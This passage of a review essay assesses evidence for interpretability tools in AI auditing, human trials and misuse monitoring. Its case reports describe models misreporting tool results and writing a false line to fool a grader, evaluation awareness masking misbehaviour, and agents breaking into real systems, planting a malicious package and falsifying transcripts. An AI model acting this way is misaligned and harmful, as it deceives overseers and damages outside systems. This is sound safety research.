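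The two studies therefore suggest that planting a behaviour separately from the rest of training may make it too easy to find, but that damage from this separate training may make some tools look worse than they are. Nobody can correct the published success rates for these opposing errors, because their balance probably differs between models and tools.

Wang and colleagues also built models with flaws that a medical AI could plausibly acquire. One tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third gave Asian patients low doses. They produced 163 versions and had an agent audit each one three times. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Preserving the original model's abilities also had inconsistent effects. A white-box tool uncovered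 more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

These are correlations, and the checks measure resemblance to the original model, which is only a proxy for realism. A model that developed a serious flaw naturally might differ from its predecessor in many other ways. Comparing planted flaws with natural ones of the same kind would settle the matter, but researchers would first have to find enough natural flaws and confirm them without the tools they want to test.

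## Trials with human users

Most of these audits used an AI agent as the investigator, so they don't show whether interpretability tools help people make better decisions. The 2025 auditing game had human investigators, but four teams were too few to settle the question.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as how few features they use.

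Each step down makes a study cheaper but its results less relevant to the people who will use the tool. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated, but also allow proxies for immature methods. Reconstruction error and automated explanation scores are both proxies.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

People can understand a model better without making better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and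 others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight. The groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because on typical apartments the model was more accurate than the participants.

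The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, even though the weights showed where it came from. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible cause was that participants had to guess the model's output first, and people who knew the weights anchored on a higher guess. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step, but seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the model. When the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected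 the price more, and the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the distraction explanation. A one-line warning, which needs no access to the model, therefore helped people with a task that seeing the weights had made them worse at.

Seeing the weights helped the researchers themselves. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing the model's large weight on bathrooms, which would have been harder to spot in a black box. Access to a model's internals may therefore help people search for its failures, even if it hinders people judging one case at a time. The experiments tested only judgments of individual cases, but auditing is closer to searching for failures.

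Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps help people predict an image classifier's answers, including its wrong ones. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw a map for each training image. Nobody saw maps during the test, because a map can give away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed the 723 who passed screening, about 30 for each type of map and task. They scored each type of map as follows:

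utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

The table shows this score over the three rounds for three of the six methods tested. The sham map highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier.

| Shown during training | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
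| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

In the first task, with wolves and huskies, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM raised people's average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The sham map did not help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed rather than from participants paying more attention. On the leaves, saliency maps gave a significant improvement and Grad-CAM did not, although Grad-CAM had done better than saliency maps on the wolves and huskies. No method helped with the foxes, which the classifier often confused.

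Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image a classifier used but not which feature of that part mattered. If a map highlights snow, the rule is obvious, but if it highlights a fox's ear, users can't tell whether the ear's shape or its colour mattered. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. But the study had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could explain the pattern, and groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

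Researchers often use the deletion test to rank attribution methods, but on these tasks a method's score was a poor guide to how much its maps helped people. The relationship between the two was weak and possibly negative.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in realistic cases with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

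Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the cases without AI.

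| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore rules out that these explanations fully protect clinicians, but they might still undo more than half of the harm.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians were shown this evidence of bias, but their accuracy still fell. Similarly, the agents in *AuditBench* sometimes had the right clue but missed what it meant. Someone who evaluated the explanations without clinicians might have concluded that they worked.

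These figures also give a rough estimate of how often predictions could be biased before the losses from the biased model outweigh the gains from the standard one. With predictions alone, the limit is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20% of cases. With explanations, it is about 33%. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the limit really differs with and without explanations. The clinicians judged written cases, so the study measured their decisions, not patients' health.

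### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

The most favourable result comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person. As AlphaZero searches for a move, it compares a preferred line of play with others that it rejects. For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated the two:

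minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v·zₜ⁺* ≥ *v·zₜ⁻* at every step *t*

Here *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ keeps the direction sparse. The researchers then found other positions that satisfied the same condition as examples of the concept.

The researchers kept a concept only if its examples could teach an early version of AlphaZero to choose the final version's moves in new positions, and only if AlphaZero's games captured the concept better than human games did.

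Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

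The study measured a skill that the grandmasters value and at which they were already among the best in the world. But it had no human control group. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests, which reduces the risk that the second set was systematically easier. Even so, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves.

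The evidence is also statistically weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses. If each of the four grandmasters had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16.

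The grandmasters also saw only positions and moves, not a readout of AlphaZero's activations. Anyone who can run the program could have shown them positions and moves, and the interpretability method only determined which ones they saw. A trial could measure what the method added by having a second group of strong players study equally difficult positions selected without it. Schut and colleagues already had a suitable collection, because they began their search with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

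### Interviews with practitioners

A study in which experts use a working tool is not necessarily a trial. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool they used lists the SAE features that contributed most to a prediction, with example images for each. A slider changes a feature's activation from *a* to *a*(1 + *m*), where *m* = −1 sets the activation to zero and *m* = 1 doubles it.

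In one task, words written on an image caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted its predictions towards lower-status jobs. Participants first inspected the features and then received the sliders for changing them. All eight corrected both errors, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. One participant corrected the first error by trial and error without identifying its cause.

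These results can't show that steering helped. No group worked without the sliders, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could explain the improvement. Because everyone succeeded, a better or worse tool might have produced the same score. The causes were also visible in the images, and one participant asked for a problem they "genuinely could not figure out" unaided. A correction counted if it changed the prediction for a single image, and three participants warned that such corrections might not generalise. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the study as exploratory.

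Interviews are a good way to find problems with a tool before paying for a trial. In one set of interviews about a steering tool, only one participant understood what the slider did to the activations. Seven tried to fix errors by suppressing features and only two by amplifying them, perhaps because the tool ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer. If a trial of this version failed, it would be unclear whether steering or the interface was at fault.

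### Designing a trial

To test whether explanations improve doctors' use of a diagnostic model, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work alone, with the model's answer, with the answer and an explanation, or with the answer and a sham explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures how much the model's answer helps. Comparing the second and third measures what the explanation adds, and comparing the third and fourth shows whether the explanation's content is responsible.

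A trial can make an explanation look much more useful than it is if it doesn't include a comparison with people who see only the model's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Without the middle figure, readers might have attributed the whole six-point gain to the heat maps. The heat maps added at most 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also went through the three conditions in a fixed order, so even the 0.8 could come from practice.

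A sham should look like the real explanation but carry no information about the model's reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes shams made from explanations that listed each factor's contribution to an insulin dose, by shuffling which contribution went with which factor. Experts checked that the shuffled versions did not happen to describe a plausible rare case, and the doctors did not know the explanations were faulty. If doctors do equally well with shuffled explanations, the real ones may reassure them without improving their decisions.

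An explanation is also worth comparing with one written by a person, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call an important baseline. Another baseline, for a language model, is the model's own written explanation, which the benchmark *Pando* showed can be a strong baseline when it is true. The effect of such explanations on people also needs testing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that studies of doctors assisted by language models have mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were right, and have neglected how explanations influence the doctors.

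The main outcome should be success at the task, because trust can rise without any improvement in decisions. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights reported more confidence in it than people with the complex black box, but followed it no more closely. The imaging review describes a randomised study of 118 people that tested counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change to alter the model's answer. These images scored higher than two other kinds of explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The results justify further study of counterfactual images, but do not show that they would improve anyone's diagnoses.

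Researchers should also report results separately for cases where the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 77% of cases. If explanations make them accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 10% of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 86.5%. The explanations would look like a success, but they would make safety reviewers much worse at their job of catching errors.

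Some studies can't show how explanations affect people when the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers tested only cases where the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects. The order of cases also matters. People trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last.

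Explanations also take time to read. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case and is right 80% of the time decides 24 cases correctly in an hour. If explanations raise accuracy to 90% but each case takes three minutes, the reviewer decides only 18 correctly. The added accuracy may be worth the extra time for a few critical decisions, but not for a long queue of routine ones. A trial can measure this trade-off by recording time or by giving every group the same total time.

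Sample size is the main practical obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people who each make one decision. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% takes about 55 people per group, and a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385. Few companies could find that many skilled auditors.

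A crossover trial needs fewer people, because each person works on some cases with the tool and on others without it. Researchers should randomise the order and which cases come with the tool. Even then, people may carry over what they learned from one case to the next. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the simple model's weights made first estimates closer to its predictions, before seeing those predictions. An auditor who has used a tool on one model may also know better what to look for in the next model without the tool, which would make the tool appear less useful than it is.

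### AI agents as users

AI agents now do much of the work that people do in these trials. Barez and colleagues devote a section to automated interpretability agents, and the recent auditing benchmarks use agents as investigators. Results from human users may not apply to agents. An agent can read many more features or explanations than a person can, so information overload may affect it differently, although extra output distracted the agents in *AuditBench* too. A heat map that makes a pattern obvious to a person may also be a poor format for an agent.

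Agents are easier to experiment on than people because nothing carries over from one run to the next. But even hundreds of runs with the same agent provide evidence about only one kind of user.

People may still make the final decision, such as whether to delay a release, after reading an agent's report. Researchers could test whether an interpretability tool improves these decisions by randomly giving decision-makers reports that agents wrote with or without the tool. The trial should include some reports with wrong conclusions, because the tool could make an agent's mistakes more convincing.

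## Case reports from investigations of real models

Developers also use interpretability tools to investigate behaviour that nobody planted, and they have published several accounts of a tool helping to explain what a real model did. These accounts resemble medical case reports, which describe what happened to one patient. A case report can reveal a rare side effect before any trial does, but it can't show how common the effect is, because it doesn't count the patients who took the drug without trouble. Similarly, published successes with an interpretability tool can't show how often the tool helps, because the failures usually go unreported.

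Four questions help separate strong case reports from weak ones. Did the investigators state their hypothesis before they checked it? Did they check it against evidence that doesn't share the tool's errors? Would a black-box search have led to the same explanation? How many attempts with the tool failed?

### Odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated one Russian reply by reading NLA explanations of the model's activations. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. They mentioned Russian even at tokens before "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

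They then searched the NLA text from five transcripts for language names. In each transcript, the model had switched to a different language. Mentions of that language appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Because all five transcripts contained a switch, the comparison doesn't show how often an NLA mentions a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

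Because the fixation came before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the prompts of some examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

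This is good confirmation because the hypothesis was about something outside the model, and checking the data could have proved it wrong. It doesn't fully establish the cause, since a very large dataset may contain faulty examples that have little effect. Retraining without those examples and counting the language switches would show whether they caused the switches.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked a supervised tool, such as an activation oracle, to get the same lead. But an engineer could have found the data without any interpretability tool, by running a language detector over the training set and listing the examples whose prompt and response were in different languages. Some of those would be legitimate translation exercises, which the engineer would have had to filter out. The NLA may well have saved time, but the case doesn't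 show that it was necessary.

In the second case, automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the testers told the model to use a code tool to work out a sum. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. It could have been deliberately hiding the tool's output or trusting its own arithmetic.

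The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In an attribution graph they built next, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

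The graph supports the first half of this account, that the model had already calculated an answer. It doesn't test the second half, about intent. That half depends on the NLA not having mentioned deception earlier, which is weak evidence from a method that often gets details wrong. A black-box experiment could also have tested the first half by making the sum too hard to do without the tool. If the model relies on its own arithmetic, it should then report the rigged result.

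In a third case, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, after its own calculations had repeatedly given 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised training problems that came with wrong answers before they used NLAs to investigate. Testing a prior hypothesis is fairer than testing one formed while reading the NLA text, but it also means that the idea didn't come from the tool.

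### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model's written output did not explain why, but the NLA explanations described reasoning about a grader and using the line to mislead it.

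Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The NLA's explanation added that the motive was to fool a grader, which would be more worrying than a careless mistake and would call for a different response. But the language model inside the NLA could have inferred that motive from the same evidence a human reader had.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in a toy experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one without the formula. It never mentioned the reward, but NLA explanations did.

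The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token in the formula and steered the model with this edit, as they had when they changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. This is more convincing than the rhyme experiment because the edit reversed the incentive without naming the desired answer.

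The experiment supports the claim that an NLA can read what a model represents about rewards. It supports the Mythos Preview case only indirectly, because that case involved a different model and a much more complicated task. The toy behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

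Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports the figures from the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. It might therefore have behaved well because it recognized the tests.

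Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this awareness. They found some by contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario real and one that called it fictional. They then steered the model away from these directions and ran the scenarios again. The model voiced suspicion less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in as many as 8% to 9% of cases, though most settings gave rates between 0% and 5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

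A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so many of the steered results don't clearly differ from the original. The highest rates do clearly differ, but they come from the directions that had the largest effect. They also describe a model in an artificial state, so they don't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. According to Henry, even the worst steered result was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thought that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming.

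In this case, the model's own output had already suggested the hypothesis, and the readout made it possible to test. Investigators could instead have used a black-box method, rewriting the scenarios until the model stopped suspecting them, but this is difficult with a model that is good at recognising tests.

Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction at Google DeepMind, describes this as a good example of useful interpretability work. He stresses that the method was simple and that ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing. This case comes closer than the previous ones to showing that interpretability is useful, because the result bears directly on a decision. A developer who saw only the score of zero would have trusted the model too much.

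### Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model wrote throughout that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

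In its July report, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. Investigators who want to know what a model believed therefore have reason to examine its internals.

Most of the evidence against the model's account nevertheless came from black-box experiments. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. They also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the system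 was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely as before to continue. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Anthropic used two white-box tools, NLAs and the template lens, to check whether the model had doubts that it didn't write down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA text indicated that the environment was real.

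Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. That is a fair reading, because the NLA figure has no obvious baseline. Running the NLA on an exercise where the network really was simulated would show how often the same signal appears by mistake. An NLA also normally starts as a copy of the model it reads, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real, so the NLA may have reached that conclusion even if the model in the incident had not. In some of the published examples, "real" might mean only that a web page had loaded properly.

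The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They counted a sign only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 defended its actions, 103 (4%) contained one. Anthropic points out that NLA phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" could simply describe those answers, because the model was writing a justification.

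A similar analysis of a second incident, involving an unreleased research model, included a useful control. When investigators asked the model whether it would attack a target it knew to be real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on with the task in 210 of those. The NLA showed rationalisation in ten of the 210 and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the control consisted only of the other 15 answers in which the model said no, there was about a 50% chance of seeing no rationalisation in them even if it were equally common in both groups.

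Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the interpretability results, because researchers have more experience interpreting the former. Investigators want white-box tools because the model's own account may be unreliable, but they don't yet trust the tools enough to overrule that account.

### An investigation without internals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also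 spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. The investigators could not run the model or read its activations because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query it either. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

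The investigators still worked out how the agents had found one another and divided up the work, and why they had attacked Hugging Face (mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them). Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A white-box tool would have added little to these findings.

Interpretability might have helped where the records were less reliable. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications. METR could not rule out that it had missed others that were harder to detect. The investigators also relied on another OpenAI model to analyse most of the material, and they could not be sure that it had been honest with them.

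Investigators can recover a model's activations after an incident by running the same model on a complete record of what it read and wrote. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, which could change the recovered activations. To make this recovery possible, a developer has to preserve exact transcripts and a way to run the model securely.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. If its investigators can use their own white-box tools, they could independently check Anthropic's readings.

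### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Interpretability can also be useful outside AI safety if a model has learned something about the world that people don't know. An example is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. The 2025 preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that Pleiades detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood.

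The researchers wanted to know which properties of the fragments Pleiades relied on, and expected methylation to matter most. Linear probes showed that the model represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained an SAE on the model's last layer and measured how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

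To test this lead, they built a simple classifier that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

| Markers used by the classifier | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
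|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Testing on new people is important because, with 2,478 candidate measures and 81 people, some measures will look useful by chance. But 25 people are too few to show that fragment length is better than methylation, since the intervals overlap widely. The classifier with all three kinds of marker scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

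Fragment length could also reflect how laboratories handled the samples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that the type of collection tube and processing delays can change the distribution of lengths. Goodfire ranked the measurements within each person to reduce such effects, but acknowledges that the signal might still come from a confounder. Success in a second study makes a confounder less likely, unless both studies handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy people.

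The marker has reached the second of Pepe and colleagues' five phases of biomarker development. Researchers have a blood test that may separate people with diagnosed Alzheimer's from people without it, but they have not shown that it detects the disease early or that anyone would benefit from taking it. Goodfire describes the work as a proof of concept in the report, but promotes it on its *Life Sciences* page as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model.

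The finding was also less surprising than the word "novel" suggests. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* describes an earlier comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between people with Alzheimer's and healthy people, and cancer researchers already used fragment length as a marker. A team that tried a simple classifier on each known property of cell-free DNA would probably have found the same signal without examining Pleiades's internals. Interpretability gave the researchers a reason to try fragment length first, which is valuable when there are many candidates and each is expensive to test.

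### How the cases compare

| Case | Hypothesis before the check? | Independent confirmation? | Would a black-box search have found it? | Failed attempts counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, wrong language | Yes | Yes, in the training data | Probably, with a language detector | No |
| Opus 4.6, rigged tool | Yes | For the arithmetic, but not for intent | The arithmetic, probably | No |
| Mythos Preview, grader | Yes, but no direct check followed | Only a toy test on another model | The false line, but not the motive | No |
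| Sonnet 4.5, test awareness | Yes | Yes, the model's behaviour changed | The awareness, but perhaps not its effect | Partly, as a range of results |
| Mythos 5, hidden doubts | Yes | Weak | Biased reasoning, but not hidden doubts | Partly, as rates |
| Alzheimer's marker | Yes | Partly, in 25 new people | Probably | No |

A "yes" in the first column means only that the investigators say the hypothesis came first. None of them cites a dated record that would prove it.

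The third column may underrate the tools, because an explanation often looks easy to find once somebody has found it. Nanda says his team found SAEs good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, although simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept. Most benchmarks specify the concept in advance, so they could miss this benefit. To measure it, an investigator without the tool could write down their best explanations of a puzzling behaviour before a colleague with the tool reports any.

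The last column is the easiest to improve. A team could log each behaviour when someone first opens the tool to investigate it, then record whether the tool suggested an explanation and whether an independent check confirmed it. If six of 40 investigations ended in a confirmed explanation, the success rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 30%. This would be a rough estimate for one team and one kind of problem, but other developers could use it to judge how much to expect from the tool.

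## Evidence from monitors in use

Investigators use an interpretability tool after someone has noticed odd behaviour, whereas a monitor runs continuously on every conversation or a regular sample and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. AI developers have published very little data on how their monitors perform in use, and most of their figures come from tests they ran before deployment.

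The best-documented monitors are probes that detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because many harmless requests look similar, such as a programmer asking Gemini to check code for weaknesses or a student asking how a famous breach happened.

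Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, but the activations for a full training set of inputs that long don't fit in the memory of Google's chips. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short inputs. The usual designs then missed most attacks in long inputs, which consisted mostly of computer code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short inputs and 99.1% in long ones. An attention probe, the weighted-average design that Kantamneni and colleagues had used as a baseline against SAEs, missed 10.0% in short inputs and 87.9% in long ones.

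Averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long input. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score +10 each, and the other 900,000 tokens score −1 each. The average is about −1, so the input looks harmless.

One remedy is to use the highest-scoring token instead of the average. The researchers' MultiMax probe does this for several patterns at once:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*vₕ·yⱼ*)

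Here *yⱼ* is the activation at token *j* after a small network has processed it, and each *vₕ* is a learned direction. MultiMax missed 0.4% of attacks in long inputs but flagged 7.8% of long harmless ones. A longer input has more tokens that could score too high by accident. If one token in ten million does, an input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance.

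As a compromise, the researchers chose a design that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This prevents the rest of the input from diluting a short attack and usually reduces the effect of a single stray token.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
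| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines error rates from nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

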